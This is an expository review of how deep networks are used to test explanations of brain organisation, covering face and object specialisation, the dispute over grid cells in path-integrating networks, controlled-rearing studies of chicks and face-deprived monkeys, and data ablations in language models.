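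In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex through Anatomically Constrained Deep CNNs* (2019), Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues suspected that the optic nerve affects which filters the retina develops, because it has far fewer fibres than the eye has light-sensitive cells. They trained a network divided into a "retina" and a "cortex" to classify small pictures. When the retina could pass on many channels (sets of units that apply the same filter across the picture), it learned edge detectors. When they cut the number of channels sharply, the retina learned spot-like filters instead, and edge detectors appeared just after the bottleneck.

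The researchers also varied the number of layers in the model's cortex. With a deep cortex, the model's retina passed on a fairly faithful version of the picture. With a shallow one, it discarded more and picked out features useful for the classification. The researchers therefore predicted that animals with simpler brains, such as frogs and salamanders, should have retinas that do more specialised processing than those of primates. Biologists can check this prediction in real eyes, whereas they already knew about the spot-like filters when the researchers built the model.

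### Why faces and objects separate

In the human brain, some areas respond far more to faces than to other things. Dobs and colleagues tested whether this division could arise simply because one system has to recognize both faces and objects. They trained a single network to recognize about 450 kinds of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. The network had more than 100 million weights, and its layout reserved no part for faces.

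They then disabled units in the trained network. Silencing some units damaged face recognition and left object recognition largely intact, while silencing others did the opposite. Damage to an early layer, which handled simple shapes, harmed both tasks equally. The two tasks therefore shared an early stage of the network but relied on different units in later stages. Katharina Dobs told The Transmitter that this division is "a result of trying to do both of these tasks well."

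Kanwisher and colleagues point out that such an answer raises a further question, the "why of the why". If the brain separates faces from objects because it has to recognise both, why does doing both well lead to separation? One hypothesis was that the separation arises because all faces share a basic shape, with two eyes above a nose above a mouth. Recognising a person therefore means measuring small differences within a fixed arrangement, whereas a system can tell a chair from a car by overall shape. If so, a network should form separate units only for categories whose members share a shape.

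Food was a good test because a banana, a pizza and a bowl of soup have no shape in common. A network trained to classify foods alongside other objects still developed separate processing for food. A shared shape is therefore not necessary for separation, although it may still contribute for faces. The researchers had not expected this result, partly because nobody then had evidence of specialised food processing in the visual cortex. Other teams have since found areas of the human brain that specialise in food, so the researchers could not have chosen the experiment to match those findings.

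*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) offers part of another answer. In very small networks built for precise control, units specialised only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and did so more readily when the network had few resources. Dividing a network into physical modules did not guarantee that the modules took on different jobs. Scarcity may not explain the face network, which had over 100 million weights and wasn't obviously short of resources. One could test this directly by training networks of several sizes on the same two tasks and checking whether the separation weakens as size increases.

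Some psychologists have long held that the brain's "face" system is a general system for expert recognition, which car or bird experts can also use. They cite bird experts, whose inversion effects for birds are as large as those for faces. Yovel and colleagues' results undermine this inference by showing that separate systems can produce equal effects. The same effect appeared in two networks, one trained on faces and one on birds, and neither showed it for the other's pictures. But the researchers trained each network on its own, so the results cannot show that a single brain learning both would process them separately.

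Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs give more direct evidence in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*. Networks first trained on general object recognition were better at learning fine distinctions in a new domain than networks first trained on faces. This implies that a brain would learn to recognise cars less well by reusing its face system than by using its general object system.

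Sometimes a quirk appears only when a network is trained on two tasks together. People often see faces in objects such as electrical sockets, which psychologists call face pareidolia. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks on different combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects. Networks whose training included categorising objects represented these illusory faces more like people do. Only a network trained both to identify faces and to categorise objects relied on face-like features such as eyes when it classified the pictures as faces.

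### When a match with people is good evidence

Researchers can train networks on many tasks and compare them with many human traits, so some matches will occur by chance. To guard against this, Kanwisher and colleagues recommend checking that the trait appears across many architectures and settings, comparing the favoured task with many rivals, and looking for the smallest difference between tasks that is enough to produce the trait. They also recommend checking that the effect in the network matches the human one in size as well as direction, and preregistering predictions by publishing them before running the experiment.

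The existing experiments follow this advice unevenly. The face-detection control comes close to the smallest sufficient difference, because it changes what the network must do with faces but keeps its exposure to them the same. The hearing studies averaged results over ten architectures chosen from a large search. Matching the size of an effect is harder, since a network's AUC and a person's accuracy are not on the same scale. Rajesh and colleagues argue that the direction of a network's effect should count for more than its distance from the human score. If people score 0.1 on some measure, networks that score 0.3 and −0.1 are equally far away, but only the first has the human trait.

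Their survey of 32 networks also shows the risk of testing only one architecture. Architecture influenced 15 human-like traits more than the training pictures or the training method did. But Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive psychologist at Google DeepMind, told The Transmitter that once architectures are good enough, the data and the training process shape a network's internal representations much more than architecture does. The two views may be compatible, because Rajesh and colleagues measured specific perceptual quirks. Their result also depended on how widely they varied each factor, and they compared 14 architectures but only three kinds of training picture.

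The factors can also interact. Under Weber's law, the smallest change people can notice is proportional to the starting amount, so an extra centimetre is obvious on a short line but invisible on a long one. Transformers trained on scenes or faces followed this law, but none of the object-trained vision transformers did, so someone who tested only object-trained networks would have attributed this failure to the architecture.

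Even a careful match cannot establish which task is responsible for a trait, because different tasks can lead to the same one, as the inversion effects for cars and birds show. The human face inversion effect could therefore reflect a general need to make fine distinctions, and appear for faces because they are what people most often have to distinguish. Training on more rival tasks narrows the explanations but cannot cover every possible task.

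The other problem is that a task can have many solutions, so a network may do what people do by a quite different method. Cao and Yamins (2021) reply in *Explanatory models in neuroscience: Part 2* with the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can perform it and the more alike those systems must be. There are far fewer ways to recognise thousands of people from any angle and in any light than to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A brain and a network that both succeed at the harder task are therefore more likely to use similar methods.

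The principle is a reason to prefer difficult, realistic tasks, and the hearing experiments support that choice, since networks trained in easier surroundings behaved less like people. But researchers cannot tell from it how hard a task must be before the solutions converge, or which of their features will converge. Mehrer and colleagues' networks learned the same task from different starting weights and still differed substantially in their middle layers. The principle also does not solve the first problem, because two hard tasks may share a solution. Researchers disagree about how far it applies to navigation, where the appearance of grid cells (units that fire at regularly spaced locations) may depend on other settings as well as on the task.

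## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate: a dispute over settings

Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced places. The places form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor, which researchers usually call hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, where place cells each fire at one or a few locations. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, shifted relative to each other. A rat has a handful of modules with different spacings.

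Grid cells probably help with path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) cites an experiment in which a genetic change disrupted grid cells in mice but spared other spatial cells, and the mice became worse at path integration. It is harder to explain why the brain uses triangular lattices for this. Several groups tried to find out by training networks to path-integrate and looking for grid-like units.

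### The claim that navigation produces grid cells

In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries activity over from each moment to the next. The network received the speed and turning of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, and had to produce the matching activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. The layer just before the output had 512 units. Dropout, a common training technique, silenced a random half of them at each step.

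After 15 seconds of walking, the trained network's estimate of position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. Of the 512 units, 129 had grid-like firing maps, judged by a score for six-fold symmetry. Banino and colleagues then retrained the network 100 times and found grid-like units every time. On average, 23% of units were grid-like, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. Banino and colleagues concluded that such units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

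A hundred runs are strong evidence that the result does not depend on the random seed, but they all used the same training settings. When Banino and colleagues trained without dropout or similar techniques, no grid-like units appeared, so even in their own experiments the task alone was not enough to produce them.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that Banino's units scored no higher for symmetry than smoothed random noise. They got much more regular hexagonal maps from a simpler recurrent network by imposing two conditions: the units' activity, like a neuron's firing rate, could not fall below zero, and each simulated place cell in the target had a "centre-surround" shape, active at its preferred spot and suppressed in a ring around it.

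They tested these conditions in three architectures. With broad place cells and no surround, all three learned square lattices. Adding the surround gave irregular patterns, and also banning negative activity gave hexagonal ones. One of the three did not path-integrate, since it received place-cell activity directly as input. With these targets, a network can therefore develop hexagonal maps without tracking its own movement.

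### Why the shape of the target matters

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, had already proposed a mathematical explanation. In the later version, it starts from a single unit with firing map g that must help reproduce the place-cell maps, collected in a table P. The best g minimises

‖P − ggᵀP‖² + N(g), with gᵀg = 1

The first term is the error in reproducing the place cells, and N(g) is a penalty for negative activity. If the place cells all have the same shape and cover the floor evenly, the candidate patterns are waves. A wave of frequency k reduces the error in proportion to

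λ(k) = |p(k)|²

where p(k) is the strength of that frequency in one place cell's map (its Fourier transform).

If each place cell's response is a simple Gaussian bump of width w, then p(k) = exp(−k²w²/2), which is largest at k = 0. The best pattern is therefore flat, and the theory predicts no lattice unless the arena is small enough for its walls to restrict the possible waves.

Now subtract a second bump that is twice as wide but has the same total:

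p(k) = exp(−k²w²/2) − exp(−2k²w²)

This is zero at k = 0 and falls back towards zero at high frequencies. It peaks at about k = 0.96/w, a wavelength of about 6.5w. Waves of this length are equally good in every direction, and the penalty for negative activity favours combining three of them at 60-degree angles, which produces a hexagonal lattice. The calculation also implies that researchers set the spacing of the grid when they choose the width of the place cells.

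### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how often networks develop grid cells when they learn to path-integrate. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, optimizer, activation function, dropout, random seed and how the target represented position. A network passed the navigation test if its error was below 10 cm. They counted it as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for six-fold symmetry.

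The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that nearly 90% of the networks learned the task. Fewer than 10% of all the networks had possible grid-like units, according to Schaeffer's (2022) summary of the work. Schaeffer and colleagues had concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, so a broader search would probably have found such units in a smaller share of networks.

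Whether grid cells appeared depended mostly on the training target. Networks learned no grid cells when they had to report position as x and y coordinates, as a distance and angle, or as the activity of Gaussian place cells. Lattices appeared reliably only with one centre-surround target, the "difference of softmaxes". A softmax rescales a set of numbers so that they add up to one.

The earlier papers by Sorscher's group had described a slightly different target, made by subtracting one Gaussian from another of equal height, although their code used softmaxes. In the theory, this difference matters because softmaxes give both bumps the same total, so they cancel at k = 0. If the bumps instead have equal heights on a two-dimensional floor, one that is twice as wide has four times the total, so they don't cancel and the flat pattern dominates by a wide margin. Schaeffer and colleagues found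 no grids when they trained networks on the equal-height version.

Even the successful target produced only one module of grid cells per network, and the module's spacing grew with the width the programmer chose for the target. Schaeffer and colleagues also made the target more like real place cells by giving each cell several firing locations of various sizes. Networks trained on this target navigated as accurately as the earlier ones but did not develop grid cells.

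### The reply

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues argue against the reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). By their account, Sorscher and colleagues objected to the suggestion that earlier work had involved hidden fine-tuning, and argued that the theory already covered the results of the sweep.

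This defence has considerable merit. Sorscher and colleagues list nonnegative firing and centre-surround outputs as essential in the opening summary of their 2023 paper. A network trained to report x and y coordinates lacks centre-surround outputs, so its failure to develop hexagonal grids is not evidence against the theory. But the paper's first highlight mentions only path integration and nonnegative firing, so a reader could easily mistake the choice of training target for a technicality.

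Schaeffer and colleagues replied that a theory about the structure of the target does not explain grid cells as a result of path integration. They also argued that meeting the theory's conditions is not enough to produce grid cells. Among 1,086 networks trained on differences of Gaussians within the range where the theory allows lattices, one scored better than the softmax networks, but two others with the same settings as that network and different seeds scored poorly.

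The two groups also disagreed about particular experiments. The reply included new code in which Gaussian targets produced square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices vanished when they reduced dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimizer, although the networks still navigated well. The reply also reported that grid cells survived changes in the width of the softmax target, using networks of 4,096 units and widths of 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues had used 1,024 units and widths of 8 to 20 cm. When they repeated their sweep with 4,096 units, the result still depended heavily on width. These findings can both be true, since grid cells may survive changes within the reply's 2 cm range but not across the wider 12 cm range.

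Schaeffer and colleagues insist that their complaint was never about fine-tuning as such, though their own conference poster calls the target "fine-tuned". Dorrell and Whittington consider the sensitivity interesting but "clearly not fatal since the brain could simply use these parameters". They think the target's shape is a more serious problem, because Gaussian curves fit real place cells better than centre-surround curves do.

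### "Can produce" and "tends to produce"

Both groups accept that networks trained to path-integrate can develop grid cells, and that the form of the target affects whether they do. They disagree about what this shows about the task. Researchers need only one training recipe that reliably produces a property to show that its objective *can* produce it. To show that the objective *tends to* produce the property, they need to find it across most of the recipes someone might reasonably choose for that objective.

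The second claim depends on which recipes count as reasonable, and a sweep alone cannot settle that. Suppose a sweep divides its runs equally among five targets, and one target produces grid cells half the time while the others never do. The overall rate is 10%, but it would have been 50% if the researchers had used only the successful target. The figure of under 10% therefore describes the mixture of settings that Schaeffer and colleagues chose. It is enough to refute the claim that path integration produces grid cells whatever the other settings, but it does not measure how often grid cells appear independently of that choice.

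Someone who thinks real place cells have suppressive surrounds could fairly leave the other targets out of the count. The dispute then depends on whether place cells do have these surrounds, and the evidence currently favours the critics.

It also matters how researchers chose their settings. Everyone in this field knew what grid cells look like before training a network. If a group adjusts its settings until hexagonal patterns appear, that knowledge has shaped the settings, even if nobody intended this.

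The settings involved can seem unrelated to the hypothesis. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), a network without memory learned to find its way from images. Hexagonal grids appeared only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each correction to the weights, neither of which is part of any theory of navigation. With a higher learning rate, square grids began to appear.

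### What path integration does explain

Later work gives path integration a narrower role. According to Dorrell and Whittington, models that only have to represent position well can produce hexagonal maps, but these maps, unlike those in real modules, fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other. When the same kinds of model also have to path-integrate, the lattices line up.

The reason is that a module makes it easy to update position. If all its cells have the same lattice, only shifted, then the active cell and the direction of the animal's step determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is on the floor. If the lattices were rotated relative to one another, the next cell would also depend on the animal's location.

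Dorrell and Whittington separated the two factors by calculating the best code for position under four combinations of conditions, with activity limited and never negative. In half of them the code had to allow path integration. They also compared two objectives. The linear one keeps rewarding the code for pulling apart positions that are already easy to distinguish, while the nonlinear one stops once they are far enough apart. With few neurons, the best codes were:

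| Objective | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one location each | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several irregular locations | Several modules of grid cells |

Here, whether place cells or grid cells are best depends on path integration under both objectives, which is much better evidence for its role than grid cells appearing in one trained network. But the effect holds only under particular conditions, since place cells were best in all four cases when there were more neurons than positions to distinguish. The calculation also finds the best possible code, which training may not reach, and the nonlinear objective comes from the reviewers' own earlier model.

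It is less certain that grid-like units do the navigating in trained networks. When Sorscher and colleagues silenced the most grid-like units in their networks, path integration became much worse, while silencing the least grid-like units had little effect. But Dorrell and Whittington cite two other groups whose networks could path-integrate without their grid cells. Units with striped firing maps seemed to path-integrate instead, and the grid cells emerged because the training objective encouraged them.

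Schaeffer and colleagues have since built a model that develops several modules without any place-cell targets. MIT's *New AI models emulate natural intelligence* presents this as an answer to another weakness of the earlier models, which depended on information about absolute position that an animal does not have. But the new model has its own special design choices, which Dorrell and Whittington list as a fixed overall level of activity and separate terms in the objective for preserving distances, keeping positions apart and limiting activity. Its designers also knew what grid cells look like, so it needs the same kind of sweep over settings that they applied to other models.

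Some recent models are trained to predict what the animal will sense next instead of being given a place-cell target. *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) reports that hexagonal patterns form spontaneously in such a network, which also has to path-integrate. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) tests 1,000 combinations of three settings: how quickly a unit's activity leaks away, how noisy it is and how much of the sensory input is hidden. Each combination had one run with its own seed, so a failure at any one combination may be due to the seed. Averaging the 100 runs that share a value of one setting can still reveal broad trends.

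## Raising newborn animals and networks on the same experience

When a trained network behaves differently from an adult animal, the cause could be how each one learns or what each one has experienced. Nobody has a record of everything an adult rat has seen. Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty with controlled rearing, which means raising an animal on experience that they have fully specified. They then train networks on a simulation of that experience and give them a similar test. This is the reverse of a data ablation, because the data stay as similar as possible and the learner changes. (Language researchers also use the term for training models on edited text.)

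### Chicks that have seen only one object

Newly hatched chicks suit this method because they can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, which would be a large moving object that the experimenter couldn't control. Chicks also imprint, which means that early in life they become attached to an object, normally their mother, and stay near it. Researchers can therefore tell which of two objects a chick recognises by seeing where it spends its time, without training or rewarding it.

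Wood (2013) used this behaviour in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* to study how chicks recognise an object from new angles. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The 35 chicks hatched in darkness and were moved, still in darkness, to separate white plastic chambers, each 66 cm long and 42 cm wide. Each chamber had screens on two opposite walls, and small cameras tracked the chick's position day and night for two weeks.

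In the first week, each chick saw a single virtual object, about 8 cm long, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, after the critical period for imprinting, the chick had one 20-minute test every hour. One screen showed the familiar object and the other an unfamiliar one. The familiar object appeared in 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object than near the unfamiliar one. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79% on the familiar view and 69% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

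The new views were a demanding test because the unfamiliar object appeared from the angle at which the chick had seen its own object (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*). On most trials, the unfamiliar object therefore matched what the chick had seen before more closely, pixel by pixel, than the chick's own object did.

Chicks can learn to recognise objects from very little experience, but it has to be the right kind. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that three images of an object, 15 degrees apart, were enough for chicks to recognise it from other angles. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks that had seen only line drawings of objects still performed at chance level after more than 100 hours.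 Chicks also fail to recognise an object if it moves too fast or too jerkily while they are learning it.

### Networks in a virtual chamber

Lee and colleagues built a "digital twin" of the chambers in a video-game engine. A simulated agent wandered around it while a camera on its head recorded what a chick might see. They trained 18-layer convolutional networks on 10,000 of these pictures, all showing one object from a single 60-degree range of viewpoints.

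The training pictures had no labels. One objective was to rebuild each picture from a compressed version. Two others rewarded the network for responding similarly to two altered copies of the same picture, such as a cropped copy and a recoloured one.

To test the networks, the researchers froze the weights and trained a linear readout, a single extra layer that classifies which of the two objects a picture shows. With a readout trained on 10 viewpoint ranges, all the networks did at least as well as the chicks on the other two. With a readout trained on only one or two ranges, the networks trained on altered copies still did about as well as the chicks.

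Pandey and colleagues extended this work in 2024 and also tested networks before training. They trained three seeds in each of the four rearing conditions, making 12 networks of each type. With a readout trained on 11 viewpoint ranges and tested on the twelfth, accuracy was:

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
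| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The untrained 34-layer network scored higher than the chicks on new views, so a network can match the chicks on this test without learning anything from the chamber. The improvement during training is better evidence of learning, especially for the four-layer network, which started near chance and gained about 25 points.

### What the readout adds

The readout learned from labelled pictures of both objects. The chicks had seen only one of the objects before testing and never received labels.

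In another experiment, Pandey and colleagues trained the same types of network on head-camera footage of adults doing everyday activities, which presumably showed neither object. Of 11 types of network, seven did better on the object test than their chamber-trained counterparts, two did worse and two showed no clear difference. A chick that had never seen either object would have no reason to prefer one. The readout measures whether a network's responses contain enough information to separate the objects, while a chick's choice also depends on remembering its own object and staying close to it.

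The researchers therefore made two further comparisons. First, they checked whether the networks and chicks scored poorly on the same viewpoints. For all but one of the networks trained on sequences of frames, the pattern of scores across the 12 viewpoint ranges matched the chicks' average pattern at least as well as a typical chick's did. This makes it less likely that the networks and chicks reached similar scores by unrelated methods, though the same pictures could be hard for both even if their methods differ.

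Second, they replaced the labelled readout with a decoder that learned to rebuild pictures, and they trained it only on pictures from the network's own training. They counted a smaller rebuilding error as recognition. On average, the error was smaller for the familiar object in the convolutional network and in three of four transformers. This test is much closer to the chicks' situation, but the published results compare average errors over thousands of pictures. They don't show how often a network would choose correctly, so they can't be compared with the chicks' 69%.

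### Whether networks need more data than chicks

Convolutional networks have some of the structure of pictures built in, because each unit takes input from only a small neighbourhood. Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use attention to combine them, have to learn how the patches relate, and are reputed to need far more data than animals do.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested this with an objective that uses time in place of labels or altered copies. For the picture at moment t, the error is

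error(t) = −log { [exp(s(t, t+1)/T) + exp(s(t, t+2)/T)] ÷ Σ exp(s(t, k)/T) }

Here s is the similarity between the network's responses to two pictures, T is a constant set to 0.5, and the sum covers all the other pictures in the batch. The error falls when the network responds similarly to pictures taken a moment apart and differently to the rest. Successive pictures were a tenth of a second apart, and the chicks' object turned about 2 degrees in that time. Training therefore led the network to respond similarly to slightly different views of the object, without labels marking them as views of the same thing.

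The researchers trained transformers of four sizes on 0, 1,250, 10,000 or 80,000 pictures. Accuracy rose with the number of pictures. With all 80,000 pictures and a readout trained on 11 viewpoint ranges, every size did at least as well as the chicks, and the larger transformers needed no more pictures than the smaller ones. Convolutional networks trained with the same objective outperformed the transformers by 7.3%, perhaps because of their built-in knowledge.

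The networks received 80,000 pictures, far fewer than a chick does if each tenth of a second counts as one picture. By that count, a chick that sleeps half the time gets about 3 million in its first week, before testing begins. But training went through the 80,000 pictures 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations, more than twice the chick's total. The experiment shows that views of a single object in a bare room contain enough information for a transformer to learn useful features, but not that transformers learn from those views as quickly as chicks do.

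The simulated views also differed from real ones. In the 2024 experiments, the agent kept its gaze on the object while crossing the chamber and could not see its own body, whereas real chicks can look elsewhere and see their wings and feet. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021) matched the chicks' experience even less closely. It trained networks on both objects from all 12 ranges, then used the networks' features to predict the chicks' choices.

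### Agents that choose where to go

These networks all learned from prerecorded pictures, whereas chicks decide where to walk and look. Pak and colleagues therefore gave networks simulated bodies that could move around the virtual chamber. They trained 312 agents, 26 for each combination of three learning algorithms and four rearing conditions. After a million steps, they froze the weights and tested the agents in the same way as the chicks, by recording which screen they stayed near.

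Given a choice between the familiar object and a blank screen, chicks spent 88% of their time near the object and agents 59%. All the chicks had imprinted, but only 37% of the agents had. Given a choice between two objects, 87% of chicks recognised theirs across new views, compared with 5% of agents. Another 21% of agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which was usually the closer match in pixels.

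These agents were tested in the same way as the chicks, without a readout, and did far worse than the earlier networks had seemed to. But the agents also differed from those networks. They had only two convolutional layers, and all three algorithms rewarded them for novel input, whereas imprinting is a preference for something familiar. An agent seeking novelty might stay near a moving object when the alternative is a blank screen, but would have little reason to choose it over a new object. Pak and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in memory, decision-making and action, since similar visual networks had learned suitable features. Giving the same agents an objective that rewards familiarity would be a useful test.

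The agents also differed much more from one another than the chicks did. Each agent started with different weights, and small early differences in movement changed what it saw next. Fixing the environment therefore does not completely fix the experience of a learner that can move.

The chick figures come from few animals. Judging by the published statistics, Pak and colleagues used data from 23 chicks, so 87% is 20 chicks, with a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 95%. The whole interval is far above 5%. Comparisons between rearing conditions are much less certain, because even the full group of 35 chicks averages fewer than nine per condition.

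### What a chick has before it hatches

Wood originally concluded that newborn brains have inborn machinery for recognising objects from any angle. Pandey and colleagues, including Wood, now argue that a general ability to learn from sequences of views is enough. The four-layer network supports this, since it did little better than guessing before training and improved greatly after training on views of one object. But chicks may not learn the way the network did. Evolution has shaped their wiring, and their eyes produce waves of spontaneous activity before hatching that may also train the visual system. The simulations started from random weights and left out these waves.

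Evidence suggests that chicks do start with some expectations about objects. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised chicks in a virtual world that broke the rule that objects continue to exist when out of sight. A summary of the experiment, *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*, reports that the chicks saw thousands of events that broke the rule and none that obeyed it, yet still acted as if the rule were true. There is no obvious reason to expect the same of a network trained from random weights on those events. Controlled rearing can therefore also show which expectations an animal did not learn from the experience it was given.

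### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

Researchers can also raise animals in fairly normal surroundings but remove one kind of experience. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques without letting them see faces. Their caretakers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The three macaques had toys, furry moving surrogates and daily play.

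The researchers then scanned the monkeys' brains while they looked at pictures, and compared them with four normally raised monkeys. By 200 days of age, normally raised monkeys have several face patches, areas that respond more to faces than to objects. In the face-deprived monkeys, these responses were weak, inconsistent or absent. But the face-deprived monkeys had areas for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and their brains' map of the visual field was normal. Their hand-selective areas averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the normally raised monkeys.

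In pictures containing both faces and hands, all four control monkeys looked more at the faces, while all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. If rearing had no effect, the chance of the three deprived monkeys having the three lowest preferences for faces would be 1 in 35.

Arcaro and colleagues propose that looking behaviour helps determine where face patches form. A newborn monkey's visual cortex already contains a map of the visual field. When a monkey often looks directly at faces, they repeatedly activate the part of the map for central vision, and the connections there adapt to faces. This would explain why face patches appear in similar places in different monkeys, even if monkeys have no inborn template for a face.

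Monkeys may instead be born with a face area that they lose without use, so Arcaro and colleagues write that experience is necessary for the "formation, or maintenance" of face patches. Their earlier scans favour formation, because normal monkeys had no face patches at birth and developed them over five or six months. Other evidence suggests some inborn preparation. *Face detection mechanisms*, a review, cites recordings from human babies one to four days old that showed a selective response to a face-like pattern. *Face processing in animal models*, also a review, cites Japanese macaques that preferred faces after several months without seeing any. Arcaro and colleagues object that the preference was not statistically significant in the deprived animals, but a non-significant result is weak evidence that they had no preference.

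The deprived monkeys missed more than the sight of faces. They had only masked humans for company, while the control monkeys lived with other monkeys. This seems unlikely to have caused general harm, since their other visual areas developed normally, but it could have reduced their interest in faces in particular. A closer control would be monkeys raised by the same staff without masks.

### Networks trained without faces

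Removing faces from a network's training pictures does not change its social life. For *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, a face-detection program and two people searched the 1.28 million training pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for human and other primate faces, including cartoons. The researchers removed these pictures, along with categories that had too few left, and trained AlexNet on the remaining 662,619. They compared it with a ready-made AlexNet trained on the full collection:

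| Measure | Trained without faces | Trained on all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Faces correctly told from objects | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy at identifying 133 people | 69.3% | 65.9% |
| Face-selective channels in the fifth layer | 2 | 4 |
| Average response to faces ÷ response to the next-best category | 1.29 | 3.63 |

Five more networks trained without faces also had one or two face-selective channels each, and these were again less selective than those in the ready-made network. A second architecture, ResNet-18, gave similar accuracy results, and it too identified people better when trained without faces. The researchers suggest that seeing faces during training had made the ordinary networks represent all faces more alike.

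The ready-made network is a poor control because it was trained on about twice as many pictures, and on 1,000 categories instead of 736. The differences may therefore not all come from the missing faces. A fairer control would be trained on the full set minus an equal number of pictures that don't contain faces, taken from the same categories where possible.

Before the identification test, the researchers trained new final layers on 250 pictures of each person, so the test shows that features learned from other objects are useful for faces, but not that a network can identify people without any experience of faces. The face-selective channels also may not have come from learning about objects, since *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* reports such units in an AlexNet with shuffled weights. Testing an untrained network in the same way would show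 how much object training contributed.

The face-selective channels in the ready-made AlexNet responded more strongly to upright faces than to inverted ones, although the network was trained to name objects. Exposure to faces during training may therefore be enough to make some units prefer upright faces, even though Dobs and colleagues' object-trained networks showed no inversion effect in their accuracy. The test of AlexNet's channels used only 20 faces, so this needs checking with more pictures and networks.

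Lack of experience with faces weakened face selectivity in both the networks and the monkeys, and neither result rules out weak selectivity without that experience. The results appear to conflict on whether face selectivity needs experience of faces, partly because the measurements differed. The researchers could examine every channel of the network and found two that were slightly selective. A brain scan averages the activity of many neurons in each cubic millimetre, so it could miss a few weakly selective neurons scattered among others. The network's channels also have no physical arrangement, so they cannot form a patch. Another difference is that the monkeys learned to look at hands, whereas AlexNet had no control over which images it received.

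Later results from the monkeys suggest that the timing of experience also matters. According to the review *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, the deprived monkeys' face areas never became as strong as normal ones, even after the monkeys began to see faces. Sharma et al. report that, after years of normal exposure, such monkeys did look at faces and develop face-selective responses, but these responses remained partly mixed with responses to hands and were less finely tuned to identity, expression and viewpoint. A matching network experiment would restore faces late in training and compare the result with networks trained on the same number of face pictures from the start.

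## Removing sentences from a language model's training text

Language models can tell many grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, although nobody teaches them the rules. They may have seen thousands of sentences of the same kind, or they may have inferred the rule from sentences of other kinds. Linguists have long debated a similar question about children, who accept some constructions they have rarely or never heard. Some linguists conclude that children must be born with knowledge of grammar. Researchers cannot change what a child heard, but they can delete the sentences containing a construction from a model's training text and retrain it.

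Sentences that contain a construction are direct evidence for it. Indirect evidence is anything else in the text from which a learner could infer it. A data ablation that tests whether indirect evidence is enough usually has five steps:

1. Find every instance of the construction, using a search pattern or a parser (a program that labels the grammatical role of each word).
2. Delete those sentences, or rewrite them without the construction.
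3. Add other text until the corpus has its original number of tokens again, so that the model doesn't simply get less training.
4. Train models on the original and the altered text, with several seeds for each.
5. Test them on minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

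Some of the experiments below take all or most of their sentence pairs from BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. Others use test sentences made for the construction being studied.

### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", which has "a" in front of a plural noun and an adjective in front of a number. The normal order is "five beautiful days". They searched a corpus of 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a person might encounter while growing up, and found 2,448 instances of the construction, in about 0.02% of its utterances.

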